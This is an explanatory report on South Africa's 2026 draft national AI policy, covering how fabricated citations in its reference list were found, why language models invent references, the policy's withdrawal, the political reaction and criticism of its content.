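A country that owns its computers but lacks engineers has to hire foreign firms to run them. The DCDT proposed a National AI Skills Development Strategy covering schools, colleges and universities, along with research fellowships, exchange programmes and ways for South Africans abroad to share what they know. It also planned to review the mandate of the AI Institute of South Africa and fund it adequately. The draft named AI hubs at the University of Johannesburg, Tshwane University of Technology and the Central University of Technology, and a military AI hub at Stellenbosch University.

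Retaining skilled workers is harder than training them. The drafters wanted a "more focused approach" to retention but didn't describe it. They also proposed fair wages for South Africans who do AI work for foreign companies, and psychological care for digital workers. These measures would help the workers, but could also make their jobs more attractive than jobs at local start-ups. Foreign suppliers also pay for some of the training. SAnews reports that Google's plans include a R3 million innovation centre at a technical college in Soweto.

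### No budget

The drafters intended to fund data centres, supercomputing, start-ups and research, but the draft gives no amounts in rands, even in its section on resources. The only sum of money in its 86 pages is a forecast that AI will contribute about $19.9 trillion to the global economy by 2030.

The draft proposed tax breaks and subsidies for private investors but gave no rates or conditions. It also proposed reviewing exchange controls, the rules on moving money across the border, to encourage companies to export intellectual property and bring the proceeds home. In his February budget speech, the finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, had put data centres on the same footing as electricity, ports and transport, which TechCentral understood as partly an attempt to attract investment.

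Without public money, the DCDT would have had to rely mainly on private capital for new infrastructure. Private investors can build data centres quickly, but many of the companies ready to invest are the foreign suppliers the country already depends on. TechCentral pointed out that even locally owned data centres have to buy their hardware somewhere.

### Building locally or setting rules for foreign suppliers

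Maetsa, who manages digital innovation at the energy and chemicals company Sasol, bases his case for local capacity on enforcement. He doubts that a state can govern AI responsibly without "enough" control over the underlying technology, a much weaker requirement than self-sufficiency. Suppose a regulator orders a foreign company to open its model to auditors and the company refuses. The regulator can ban the product, but the threat is weak if hospitals or banks can't work without it.

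*AI Sovereignty in South Africa*, a February 2026 commentary in JURIST, agrees that local facilities would make it easier to build systems suited to South Africa and to keep every stage of a system's life under domestic law. But it argues that the country won't come close to sovereignty without laws written specifically for AI. By that standard the draft fell short on both counts, since it included no funded infrastructure and raised legislation only as a possibility for some sectors.

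Cost is the obvious objection to building locally. A Daily Maverick article (2026) suggests sharing the cost with Europe, which also fears becoming a "digital colony" of the US and China. European and South African investors would share the risk and do more of the work locally. This would give South Africa another partner, but the underlying dependence would remain because Europe also buys much of its AI technology from the US.

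Others prefer to use foreign technology under South African rules. According to Daily News, Malatsi argued in June 2025 that investment by global cloud companies showed confidence in the country's approach to data sovereignty. He wanted to keep the cloud market competitive while protecting the national interest in data. Lourie (2025), in *China v US in tech can SA afford to pick sides*, calls for "ruthless pragmatism", with South Africa buying Chinese equipment where it is cheap and good, and American systems where they dominate, as in financial technology. He warns that every new router and payment makes the country more dependent, and he wants South Africa to admit this in its strategy and limit the risks.

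The two sides differ most over what happens when a supplier stops cooperating. A growing cloud market gives foreign companies a reason to obey local rules, and a customer with several suppliers can leave one of them. Neither helps much if a government department has built its systems around a single provider and would need years to move. The case for local capacity is therefore strongest for systems the state can't do without, such as health records or the payment of social grants. For an online shop, a foreign cloud with decent data protection is probably good enough. The DCDT could have made this distinction in the draft, which would have made the infrastructure plans cheaper.

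### What officials said later in 2026

After the withdrawal, senior politicians talked about sovereignty more than before, but they didn't all mean the same thing by it. In July, President Ramaphosa linked sovereignty to the country's appeal to digital investors (Patel, 2026, *'Digital sovereignty key to South Africa's future,' Ramaphosa says*). SAnews' *Africa in the driving seat of digital solutions* reports that he welcomed Google's plans and wanted local companies, researchers and intellectual property as well as data centres. He also spoke of choosing "partnership over isolation".

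Blade Nzimande, the science minister, had taken a harder line. In September 2025 he said that South Africa had no national sovereignty without digital sovereignty (Mzekandaba, 2025, *SA must guard its digital sovereignty, says Nzimande*). In July 2026 he met Huawei in Shanghai and, according to SAnews' *South Africa, China deepen AI and science partnership at global summit* (2026), reaffirmed cooperation with China. According to SAIIA's *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, South Africa had just become a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (Waico), a Chinese-initiated body with 29 founding countries.

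Malatsi denied that this amounted to choosing China. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africa Will Not Pick a Side Between US and Chinese*, reports that he said the country would align with neither Washington nor Beijing on AI. Two weeks later, TechCentral asked him about Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on the supply of chips, energy and minerals for AI. It had 24 signatories, none African. Malatsi indicated that nobody had asked South Africa to join and said the government would consider any request on its merits.

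TechCentral also asked how neutrality would protect access to advanced chips if the US reserved them for trusted partners. Malatsi replied that neutrality let the government consider its options "free from geopolitical barriers", and that it would keep seeking the best available technology. His reply doesn't answer the question, because the seller decides who may buy. US officials have objected to countries joining both camps, and only Kazakhstan is known to have done so. Neutrality might let South Africa spread its dependence across two suppliers, but the draft had called for plans to reduce its dependence on both.

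In September Ramaphosa raised the issue at the summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India and Russia. Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026) reports that he asked for investment in "sovereign AI capacity" for developing countries. He linked this to independent scientific evaluation of AI and mandatory reporting of serious incidents.

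A week later, sovereignty was the theme of GovTech, the government's annual technology conference. In *National Digital Sovereignty Agenda*, Malatsi (2026) told delegates that citizens had to trust that "government remains autonomous". He also admitted that the government's digital systems were still fragmented, a problem that local ownership alone wouldn't fix. In *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, Schutters (2026) noted that speakers defined digital sovereignty in many different ways.

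Stella Bvuma, who chairs the board of the State IT Agency, gave the most practical definition of sovereignty. *Sovereignty at the forefront of govt digital transformation strategy* (Tredger, 2026) reports that she described it as the ability to make accountable choices about critical public data and infrastructure. Officials should know where data are, who may access them and how services will continue if a supplier fails. A department could check its contracts against these points without waiting for a new AI policy or a South African supercomputer.

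In November Gungubele told a technology festival in Cape Town that "adoption is not the same as ownership". He said that much of the value of African users' data still left the continent, and that Africans should build, own and export technology. Tredger reports that in the same speech Gungubele cited investment by global cloud providers as a sign of progress.

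## How the fabricated references were found, 24 to 26 April 2026

In the two weeks after publication, critics wrote mainly about the draft's proposals. The reference list fills the last eight pages, and at least three people or organisations checked it at about the same time.

One of them was Tyronne McCrindle, the director of Article One, a South African group that works for public participation in government. In *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*, he recounts that he first wrote to Malatsi to ask for more time to comment on the draft. His reasons included its technical complexity and the lack of background information on the effects of AI. A few days later, someone told him that the reference list cited a journal that did not exist. He went through the list and found six works that seemed to be fabricated. When the minister's office replied that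 it could not commit to an extension, he wrote back to tell Malatsi about the six works.

MyBroadband's *I am sorry. It should not have happened. I am embarrassed* (2026) dates this second letter to Friday 24 April and reproduces the part that the activist Zackie Achmat made public. McCrindle was still asking for more time, not a withdrawal. He argued that the public now had to verify every source as well as read the policy, and that the department's failure to check the sources already pointed to negligence.

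News24, a South African news site, broke the story the next day, 25 April, in *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026). A later notice in a medical journal, *Call for comments on and withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, gives the same date and credits the report to W. Brederode and K. Moser. The article's web address contains the date 24 April, so the two journalists had probably prepared it by then. Article One therefore informed the minister before News24 informed the public, but News24's journalists also did their own checks. They went through the whole list, obtained replies from three journals and the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies, and named a work that McCrindle had missed.

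Techdirt's *South Africa Used AI To Write Its Now Withdrawn AI Policy* reports a third, automated check. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who had built software to detect hallucinated citations, flagged at least four in the draft some days before the withdrawal. Techdirt gives no exact date, and McCrindle doesn't name the person who alerted him to the missing journal, so it is unclear who noticed the fabricated references first.

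### The seven suspect works

Article One named six works and News24 named five. Four are on both lists, so they named seven different works in all. The numbers in the table are the works' positions in the draft's reference list.

| No. | Title | Authors and year | Journal, volume and pages | Named by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Challenges and Opportunities in Regulating AI: Perspectives from South Africa | Babatunde and Mnguni, 2023 | AI Policy Journal 2(3), 143–156 | Both |
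| 9 | Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa: Balancing Innovation and Accountability | Burman and Sewpersadh, 2022 | South African Journal of Philosophy 41(2), 207–217 | Both |
| 10 | Artificial Intelligence and Ethics in Emerging Economies: The Case of South Africa | Cavaliere, McGregor and Hersh, 2022 | AI & Society 37(4), 565–583 | Both |
| 19 | Accountability and Transparency in African AI Policies: Lessons from South Africa | Etale and Naidoo, 2021 | African Journal of Public Affairs 9(1), 39–52 | Article One |
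| 22 | AI Ethics in South Africa: Implications for Trust and Fairness in AI | Fourie and Botha, 2021 | African Journal of Science, Technology, Innovation and Development 13(5), 677–688 | Article One |
| 33 | Digital Rights and AI Governance in Africa: A Focus on Ethical and Legal Challenges | Karr and Smith, 2023 | Journal of African Law 67(1), 95–108 | News24 |
| 56 | The Impact of AI on Social Justice in South Africa | Smith and Mahomed, 2021 | Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy 18(3), 313–329 | Both |

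Only the first of these names an invented journal. News24 found no evidence that the AI Policy Journal exists, and no article with the cited title in any major journal. The other six name real journals, so they are harder to spot if a reader looks up only the journal. The Next Web wrongly reported in *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy* that all the journals were real.

The evidence of fabrication is strongest for the article attributed to Smith and Mahomed. Louise Simpson, managing editor of the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, told News24 that the journal had never published an article with that title or by that pair of authors.

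Dominic Griffiths, managing editor of the South African Journal of Philosophy, said his journal had not published the article by Burman and Sewpersadh, and that nobody called Burman had ever written for it. A survey of legal frameworks is also an unlikely subject for a philosophy journal. Griffiths called the entry "definitely an AI hallucination". As an editor he could be certain that the article did not exist, but he had no special knowledge of how the reference had been produced.

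Karamjit Gill, editor-in-chief of AI & Society, was more cautious about the article by Cavaliere, McGregor and Hersh and said only that he couldn't locate it. News24 didn't find it on Google Scholar either. For the Karr and Smith reference, News24 relied on its own search and quoted no editor.

The evidence of fabrication is weakest for the two works that only Article One named. Both journals exist, but the press coverage includes no reply from either, and McCrindle wrote only that the sources "seemed" fabricated. He was probably right, because their titles closely resemble those of the other works.

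### Checking one reference

A full check of a reference means confirming that the journal exists and then looking in the cited issue. The entry for Karr and Smith cites volume 67, issue 1 of the Journal of African Law. The journal is real, but News24 looked in that issue and found no such article.

A failed database search proves little by itself, because no database covers everything ever published. But a reference says exactly where an article was published, so anyone with access to that issue can check it. If the article is not there, the reference is wrong and very probably fabricated.

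The page range helps distinguish an invented work from a badly cited one. If pages 95 to 108 held an article by the same authors under a slightly different title, the entry would only be careless. News24 didn't report what is on those pages, but it had already looked for the article in the whole issue.

The next step is to search for the authors' names, in case they published the work elsewhere. "L. Smith" is too common to help much, so the search has to combine both surnames with the subject. An editor can check more reliably from the journal's own records, as Griffiths did with Burman.

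The last step is to search for the title in other journals. News24 found nothing. It printed the Gazette's title without the words after the colon, but this shouldn't have affected the result, since a search for the first half of a title normally finds the whole.

News24 also asked Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, for an outside opinion. He checked three of the citations himself and concluded that they didn't exist. He then gave them to an AI tool as a second check, and it found none of the three in common academic databases.

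### How many of the 67

News24 concluded that at least six of the 67 references were fictitious but could not establish the full number. It printed only five examples, so the sixth may be one of the two extra works on Article One's list or a different one.

The fabricated share of the 67 references is 9.0% if six are fabricated and 10.4% if seven are. DLA Piper wrote that "at least 10%" of the references to academic sources were fabricated. That is about right for seven out of 67, but most of the 67 are not academic sources. The Next Web made a similar mistake when it wrote of 67 academic citations.

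The list printed by the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies includes 28 submissions on the 2024 framework, from bodies such as Eskom, Microsoft and the City of Cape Town. The department had received 32, so four are missing from the list. McCrindle asked for copies of all the submissions to see how far companies had influenced the policy. Much of the rest of the list is reports, working papers, books and web articles. About 17 entries are academic journal articles, depending on how one classifies conference proceedings, and the seven suspect works make up roughly 41% of those.

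The remaining ten journal articles deal with machine learning, AI in general, digital trends and the Futures Triangle, and none is about Africa. If all seven suspect works are fabricated, the department listed no genuine journal articles on AI in South Africa or anywhere else on the continent, although a national policy would most need peer-reviewed research on how AI affects South Africans. The department did list other local sources, including the submissions, the presidential commission's report and a university working paper on digital platforms and employment.

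The seven suspect entries are also formatted differently from the genuine ones. Their titles are in quotation marks, and they have no web link or DOI, the permanent identifier that most journals assign to an article. The ten other journal articles have no quotation marks, and nine of them have a link or a DOI. Four more entries in the list, all about AI policy in South Africa or human rights in Africa, have the same format as the suspect ones. Somebody may have added all eleven entries at once from a single source, such as a chatbot's answer.

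The format makes the other four the obvious ones to check next, but it does not prove that they are fabricated. One of them names Pretorius, Ongeso and two colleagues at Bowmans, who did write about the framework in 2024.

### What the fabricated works supported

None of the draft's 24 footnotes cites any of the seven works. They appear only in the list at the end, so no particular statement in the draft depends on them. Twenty-two of the footnotes are in the opening definitions of AI, machine learning and deep learning. One supports the Futures Triangle, and the last gives the source of a quotation from the OECD.

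The gazetted draft contains no reference to a 2024 article by "Müller Schmidt", and its 39 pages on the six pillars have no footnotes. In early coverage, however, Schutters (2026) wrote in *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy after hallucination revelations* that the drafters had used such an article to justify their high-risk category, and that the false sources affected three of the pillars.

This limits the damage in one way, because the department could have deleted all seven entries without changing a sentence of the policy. The draft never cited evidence for any of its proposals, including the Ethics Board and the Superfund.

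A lecturer in cyber law at the University of the Witwatersrand argued, in an article republished by Stuff, that the public could not know which parts of the policy the false sources were meant to support or how far they had shaped its priorities. The lecturer wanted the department to disclose which tool it had used, who had used it and at what stage, and to review the draft section by section.

The reference list alone does not show how the fabricated references got into the policy, and there are at least two possible explanations. Someone may have written the text from real research and then asked a chatbot for a few more South African sources to fill out the list. Or a chatbot may have drafted some of the text and supplied references with it, which somebody then moved to the end. The second would be much more serious, because the policy's arguments would also need checking. Article One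 leaned towards the second explanation, and told Malatsi that the sources suggested a language model had been used to draft the policy.

### Real works with wrong details

Other references in the draft cite real works but contain errors. Entry 27 runs together two sources, a 2022 work by Human Rights Watch and a 2024 article from the news site IT-Online, probably because somebody deleted a line break. The entry for a well-known deep learning textbook lists co-authors Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville as "Yoshua, B." and "Aaron, C.", treating their first names as surnames. Another entry misspells Stuart Russell's name and calls the 2021 version of his AI textbook the third edition, when it is the fourth.

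A reader can still find these works, and mistakes of this kind were common long before chatbots. They suggest haste more than deception.

Entry 30 is harder to classify. It cites ISO/IEC 20546:2019 as an international standard on AI concepts and terminology. The standard exists, but it covers big data vocabulary, and the one on AI terminology has a different number. The error could have come from a person copying the wrong line from a catalogue or a chatbot combining a real number with a plausible title.

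The footnote on the Futures Triangle also needs checking. It cites a 2008 article by Sohail Inayatullah, but the reference list has only a 2023 article by him on the same method. Neither News24 nor Article One named the 2008 article as suspect.

### Why language models invent references

A language model writes piece by piece, predicting what is likely to come next. Its training data contain millions of references, so it learns their pattern very well: surnames and initials, a year, a title, a journal, a volume and a page range. As The Next Web explains, a model asked for a source predicts what a suitable citation would look like rather than looking up a paper.

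Suppose a drafter asks a language model for research on AI ethics in South Africa. The model produces surnames that suit the subject, then a title made of words that often appear together, such as "ethics", "trust" and "fairness". It adds a journal that covers technology in Africa and numbers in the usual format. Each part is plausible given the parts before it, but nothing in the process checks whether they belong to the same article.

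Language models usually cite famous papers correctly because the same details appear together thousands of times in the training data. The training data contains much less on a narrow subject such as South African AI law. That would explain why the draft's references on machine learning mostly point to real works while those on Africa do not, although the drafters may have found the machine-learning papers without AI.

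The model also adapts its answer to what the user seems to want. Anné Verhoef, a philosophy professor who directs the AI Hub at North-West University, told News24 that these programs always answer and predict which sources would make a text seem credible. Six of the seven suspect titles contain the words "South Africa", and the seventh contains "Africa". Someone writing a South African AI policy would hope to find such articles. Schutters suspects that the drafters had no access to subscription-only academic libraries, which would have made a chatbot's suggestions more tempting. He offers no evidence, and anyone can search for a title without a subscription.

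In guidance issued to its researchers and students after the withdrawal, Stellenbosch University (2026) warns that invented references are hard to detect because they often have correct formatting, real authors and believable dates. It cites studies in which AI tools made referencing errors in about 30% to 90% of cases. The range is wide partly because an "error" can mean anything from a wrong page number to a work that doesn't exist. The Next Web mentions a comparison of several models in which only 26.5% of the references were entirely correct, though the rest were not necessarily fabricated.

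These figures cover unchecked chatbot output. The share that gets into print is far smaller but growing. According to The Next Web, a study in Nature found at least one potentially hallucinated citation in 2.6% of academic papers from 2025, up from 0.3% the year before. The detection company GPTZero examined more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found over 100 such citations in at least 53 of them. The draft policy's total of at least six is still unusual, since GPTZero's figures average about two per affected paper.

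Search tools deal with the main cause by letting a chatbot copy an article's details from a page it has found and give the user a link to open. The benefit depends on how people use them. The chatbot may still answer without searching, mix up two results, or cite a real article for a claim it doesn't support. A working link rules out a wholly invented source, but the user has to read the article to check that it supports the claim.

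An official could have looked up all 17 journal articles cited in the draft in under an hour and a half, at five minutes each. Charlotin's software can do some of this work, although Techdirt expects many commercial products for detecting false citations to be as unreliable as the chatbots.

### The department's first reply

Before publishing, News24 asked the department whether officials had used an AI tool to write the text of the draft, the citations or both, and asked for evidence that the journal articles existed. In the reply that News24 reported, the department did not answer the question or provide the evidence. It said it was reviewing the reference list and needed time to find out how the "minor referencing discrepancies" had happened. It added that work on the draft had begun in 2024 and that the document had gone through many versions, with research, expert advice and contributions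 from industry.

The department also insisted that the problem did not affect the draft's "substance, integrity or policy direction". It called the document the "Draft National AI Policy Framework", mixing the names of the 2024 framework and the 2026 draft.

It had a point on substance, since no footnote relied on the false sources. But it had not yet found out where they came from, so it couldn't know whether the same tool had also produced parts of the text. "Discrepancies" was also the wrong word for an article that its supposed journal had never published, because no correction could lead the reader to the right work. The word does suit the misspelt authors' names and the wrong edition of a textbook.

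The reply also did little to make the draft more credible. Fourie told News24 that people would now doubt the whole document, and that the lack of oversight surprised him more than the hallucinations did. Verhoef criticised the department for not disclosing any use of AI.

Malatsi took the matter more seriously than his department had. TechCentral reported on Sunday 26 April that he had asked the director-general to investigate and act against anyone responsible for wrongdoing. He withdrew the draft later that day, saying in a statement quoted in Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings* that the failure was "not a mere technical issue".

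## The withdrawal and the political reaction, 26 April to 12 June 2026

In a statement posted on X that Sunday, Malatsi contradicted his own department. In a reply to News24 published the day before, the department had called the false citations "technical referencing matters", according to The Citizen's *Minister Malatsi takes the heat after reports of using fake, made-up research*. Malatsi wrote that the failure had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility.

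He was firm that the reference list contained "various fictitious sources", but he didn't say how many or which ones. He was less sure about the cause, calling the unchecked use of AI-generated citations only "the most plausible explanation". He had asked the director-general to investigate on Saturday, and a weekend is enough time to look up some journal articles but hardly enough to find out who added the fictitious ones and how.

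Others were soon less cautious. Goba (2026), in *Malatsi says there'll be consequences for those responsible*, wrote two days later that an internal investigation had established that AI tools were used to draw up the draft. On the same day, ANC members of Parliament wrote that internal investigations had confirmed that AI-generated citations were inserted. Malatsi's statement confirmed neither claim, as Moonstone noted at the time. Officials gave Parliament firmer information about the use of AI only on 26 May.

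Malatsi also promised that those responsible for drafting and quality assurance would face "consequence management", the usual South African term for disciplining officials. He gave no date for a new draft.

### Whether he had to withdraw it

The department could have published a corrected reference list, left the text unchanged and extended the comment period. Lucien Pierce, a technology lawyer quoted in Africa Legal's *A massive embarrassment* (2026), considered the policy well thought through and suited to South Africa, and warned against throwing it out because of its references. He expected a delay of six to twelve months before the next version. In the meantime, he wanted the regulators for finance, communications, data protection and competition to issue their own guidelines.

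Naomi Thompson, who founded a conference on legal innovation, told the same outlet that Malatsi had made the right decision. Her position is stronger because in April nobody outside the department knew whether a chatbot had also written parts of the text. Correcting the reference list would have fixed the visible problem without answering that question.

Malatsi went further in Parliament on 12 May, during his department's budget debate, calling withdrawal "the only way" to bring back a credible policy (Molefe, 2026, *Malatsi admits irresponsible AI use in policy drafting, vows tighter oversight*). This was an overstatement, because he could have suspended the consultation until the investigation was finished. But a suspended draft with invented sources would have stayed in public view for months, and critics would have kept asking why he was keeping it.

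### The apology

The written statement contained no apology and attributed the failure to the department. Malatsi apologised the next morning on SABC News, the public broadcaster's news service, where he called the affair a "massive embarrassment" to the department and the government. He said that, as the executive authority, he had to take responsibility for the lack of "robust oversight". MyBroadband reports that he also said he had reviewed the policy many times and added, "We missed this."

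Malatsi spoke most directly about his own part in an interview reported in eNCA's *Malatsi calls AI policy blunder 'quite embarrassing'*. "My signature is on the document," he said, accepting full responsibility. He also spoke of the trust ministers place in the officials who do the work. On the radio station 702, he said there was "a feeling of being misled".

Malatsi may have reviewed the policy often and still missed the false sources, since ministers normally read a draft for its proposals and leave the reference list to others. His remark about being misled is harder to defend, because it implies that somebody deceived him. An official who pasted in a chatbot's references without checking them would have been careless, but might have believed they were real. Malatsi declined to give 702 details of the disciplinary process, to avoid influencing it, but his remark about being misled had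 already suggested where he thought the fault lay.

### Diko, Macpherson and the DA

Khusela Sangoni Diko, the ANC MP who chairs the portfolio committee, had called for the withdrawal before Malatsi announced it. She told him on X to pull the draft, put it through a rigorous review "without using ChatGPT this time" and publish it again once he could take full ownership of it. She also accused him of looking for a scapegoat, "or should we say a scape-bot?" She was probably responding to his request that the director-general find those responsible.

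Dean Macpherson, the minister of public works and a DA colleague of Malatsi's, replied that her post was "the very definition of grandstanding". *Minister Solly Malatsi's withdrawal of draft national AI policy* (Tembo, 2026) reports that she responded by calling DA ministers the epitome of populism. She told Macpherson to prepare a defence that would get Malatsi "out of this hot mess".

Macpherson had a point about Diko's tone, but in the remark quoted in the press he addressed only that and did not defend the draft or how the department had checked it. Malatsi then did what Diko had asked, which made the quarrel look rather pointless. A better defence of him would have been that he withdrew the draft within a day of News24's report, ordered an investigation and answered questions in public.

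The affair was particularly awkward for the DA, which, as TechCentral pointed out, had joined the coalition in 2024 promising sharper governance and more accountability than the ANC had delivered. One of the harshest critics was Phumzile van Damme, a former DA politician who had been the party's communications spokesperson for more than five years before an acrimonious departure in 2021. She held both the department and the ministry responsible and rejected the idea that a junior official could carry the blame. She also warned that the affair could become a global story about the pitfalls of AI. Reuters reported the withdrawal internationally on 27 April in Peyton's *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*.

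### What the ANC and the opposition demanded

On 28 April the ANC's study group on communications, made up of the party's MPs who follow the department's work, published a much longer attack, the ANC Parliamentary Caucus' *Statement on Minister Malatsi's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group called for Malatsi to appear before the portfolio committee as soon as possible. It wanted a full account of the internal review, including which officials had drafted and checked the document and what discipline they faced. It also wanted the department to base the redraft on real consultation and human expertise, without "AI-generated shortcuts".

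These demands were reasonable, and Malatsi had already promised part of what the group wanted. But some of its accusations went beyond the evidence. The title refers to "Minister Malatsi's use of artificial intelligence", although nobody had shown that he had used any AI tool himself. The group also wrote of a policy "drafted by AI", when the public evidence at that point concerned the reference list.

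The study group added that it had been planning its own public hearings on the draft to prepare a formal comment before the June deadline. It did not claim to have noticed the false references before the press did.

Malatsi wrote to Diko the same day to tell her about the withdrawal and ask to appear before the committee. The department maintained that he had sent the letter before the ANC group published its demands (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Malatsi asks to appear before Parliament*). The ANC wanted him to appear as soon as possible, while he asked to come once the department had finished its investigation and a plan to correct the problem. The ANC largely got its way, because the committee heard him on 26 May, before the investigation had finished.

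The uMkhonto weSizwe (MK) Party, the largest opposition party, said the department was "asleep at the wheel". It objected that Malatsi's emphasis on AI-generated citations blamed the tool instead of the people using it. This is a little unfair to Malatsi, who had said that people failed to verify the citations, but the party was right that explaining how the references arose does not excuse anyone for publishing them.

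Malebo Kobe, an MP for the smaller opposition party ActionSA, called the affair "a profound breach of trust" between the executive and the public in the budget debate on 12 May. According to Molefe, she said that any minister who had signed such a document would have resigned long ago. She joked that the department seemed to have stopped working when its ChatGPT subscription ran out. Malatsi, who remained in office, told MPs that the department would enforce an internal policy on responsible AI use and review how it develops policy.

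### The Cabinet's share of the responsibility

The ANC study group blamed Malatsi and his department and did not mention that the Cabinet, which included ANC ministers, had approved the draft. Its statement included the date of the approval, 25 March, but wrongly linked it to the public comment period. MyBroadband pointed out that Ramaphosa and the rest of his Cabinet had approved the draft before publication.

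There is still a good case for putting most of the blame on Malatsi. His department chose the sources and had the staff to check them, while the other ministers had to rely on him as the minister who brought them the draft. He also signed the notice on 9 April, after his colleagues had finished with the draft, so he had the last chance to stop it.

ANC MPs were also entitled to question him, because Parliament has a duty to oversee ministers even when an MP's own party has ministers in the same government.

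Much of the excuse for the other ministers, that they relied on Malatsi, also applies to him, because he relied on officials. The study group complained that the false citations had passed through "multiple layers of departmental review", but it did not mention that the draft had also gone through the clusters of directors-general and the Cabinet. If the department's lack of "basic human oversight" was a catastrophic failure, those who approved its work also failed, at least to a lesser degree. The Constitution's rule of collective accountability supports the same conclusion.

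It is difficult to judge how much smaller, because Cabinet papers are confidential. Outsiders can't tell whether ministers received the full 86 pages, a summary, or an earlier version without the false references. The Cabinet had also agreed only to ask the public for comments, which calls for less checking than adopting a final policy.

South African politicians seem to have treated the affair as the responsibility of one department and its minister from the start. The ANC and the DA were partners in government but rivals in the coming local elections, so neither had much reason to be generous to the other. Their rivalry probably doesn't fully explain the ANC's silence about the Cabinet, because the MK Party, which was outside the government and had every reason to attack all of it, also traced the draft from officials and advisers no further than "the minister's desk".

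### How the withdrawal became official

Malatsi's post on X did not remove the draft from the Government Gazette. The formal steps took almost seven weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 April | Notice 3880 publishes the draft and invites comments |
| 26 April | Malatsi announces the withdrawal |
| 4 June | Malatsi signs the withdrawal notice |
| 5 June | The Presidency announces that the Cabinet has approved the withdrawal |
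| 10 June | The comment period ends |
| 12 June | Notice 3978 publishes the withdrawal in Government Gazette 54840 |

Ntshavheni made the 5 June announcement. SAnews quotes her as saying that the withdrawal would allow the government to rework the policy so that it met its goals and set national standards for the ethical use of AI. She doesn't mention the invented sources in the quoted explanation. She also dated the draft's publication to March, the month the Cabinet first approved it.

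Going back to the Cabinet made sense because it had agreed to the publication. It is less clear whether Malatsi legally needed its approval. If he did, he couldn't have completed the withdrawal alone, although he said "I am withdrawing" in April. Neither Ntshavheni's remarks nor the notice gives a reason why the approval came 40 days later.

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) is two sentences long and gives no reason. It withdraws the draft "in its entirety effective from the date of publication". That date much more naturally refers to the notice's own publication on 12 June, because a notice normally takes effect when it appears, but the wording alone could also mean the draft's publication on 10 April.

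On that reading, Notice 3880 formally stood for 47 days after Malatsi disowned it. The invitation to comment ran until its deadline on 10 June, and the department cancelled the consultation two days later. Publications differed on which step made the withdrawal official. Africa Legal wrote on 27 April that Malatsi had "officially" withdrawn the policy, while ITWeb (2026) used the same word for the June notice. Michalsons called the period between the two steps a "holding pattern".

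The draft had never been binding, so the gap mattered mainly to people who were still writing comments. In May the Gazette's invitation to comment was still valid, but the minister had already said publicly that he would not proceed with the text. People might have spent weeks on careful submissions that nobody in the department was waiting for.

Malatsi did not say in his April statement or the June notice whether the department would keep the comments it had already received and use them for the redraft. He told SABC News that the department would publish a revised version for comment, which suggests a new round of consultation but doesn't establish what happened to comments from the first. Comments on the proposed institutions or the Superfund would have been as useful after the withdrawal as before it. Without a commitment from the department, the safe course for people who had commented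 was to keep a copy and submit it again when the next draft came out. ITWeb reported in June that the department planned to publish that draft in January 2027.

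## Criticism of the policy's content, April to August 2026

Much of the published comment on the draft was favourable before the false references came to light, and a good deal of it came from law firms. Coelho, Ramages and colleagues (2026), of Bowmans, called the draft a significant step and told businesses to consider how their contracts and their handling of data and risk might have to change. On 22 April Olivier and Ngidi (2026), in *South Africa’s Draft National AI Policy*, welcomed an "important shift" from conceptual discussion to a structured framework. The Citizen's *Government publishes draft AI policy for public comment* reported that experts found the draft grounded in constitutional values, but those experts were the same Bowmans lawyers.

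In their note for clients, Coelho and colleagues listed the proposed bodies without asking whether South Africa needed them or could pay for them. Lawyers write such notes mainly to explain a document and what clients should do about it.

When News24 first asked about the references, the department insisted that the problem did not affect the draft's substance. Few people had criticised the proposals by then, but that is weak evidence that people agreed with them, because the public had had the draft for only two weeks. Almost seven weeks remained for comment, and McCrindle was already asking for more time.

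The harshest criticism came after the withdrawal. On 4 May, Phillip de Wet (2026) argued in *Hallucinations aren't the big insult in SA's draft AI policy* that the fake references were not among the draft's ten worst problems. He didn't provide a numbered list of ten, but his complaints are specific enough to check against the text.

### Too many new bodies

De Wet objected that the draft called for six new "regulatory-type bodies" while giving the work of regulating AI to existing regulators such as ICASA. The draft does call for six new bodies, but "regulatory-type" does not accurately describe a compensation fund or an institute that writes guidelines. The Commission could also house some of the others, so the draft would not necessarily create six separate offices.

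His point about overlap is stronger. Putting several bodies in one building would save money but would not settle which regulator acts first.

He also mocked a possible seventh body, which the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies had raised as a question, that would accredit developers, organisations and end-users of AI. Taken literally, this could mean that anyone who uses a chatbot needs accreditation. An earlier paragraph in the draft connects end-users with ethical standards instead, so the drafters probably conflated two ideas.

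De Wet also complained that nobody had defined how the AI-powered monitoring centre would make government and society more efficient, and the draft indeed doesn't explain this. He treated the centre as needless bureaucracy, but a related proposal raises a more serious worry about privacy. The drafters wanted a mechanism to combine data from different sources into "a complete security and activity view", but they didn't specify whose activity it would cover or who could see the result. Although the draft's general commitment to data protection law would apply, such a system needs its own limits.

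### Vague wording and missing choices

De Wet's main criticism was that the draft "does not contain any policy". He argued that the drafters presented every possible approach and either wanted the government to implement all of them equally or put off the decision. He was wrong about "equally", because the drafters wanted the mix to depend on each sector's needs. But they ended their discussion of the options by writing that, before anyone considered further kinds of regulation, "there must be clarity on the best policy and strategy approaches", which a national policy is supposed to provide.

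He went too far in claiming that the government had made "not a single decision of consequence". The department had made decisions that a company could start preparing for: to keep existing regulators in charge of their own fields, to make rules stricter where risks are higher, and to require plain-language notices about automated decisions.

The explanatory note describes the draft as a work in progress, which offers a defence against the criticism. Fasken accepted this in April and called the draft an early-stage record of the government's thinking. However, the foreword refers to "this comprehensive policy" and the conclusion calls it a "strategic blueprint", so readers could reasonably judge it by those words as well.

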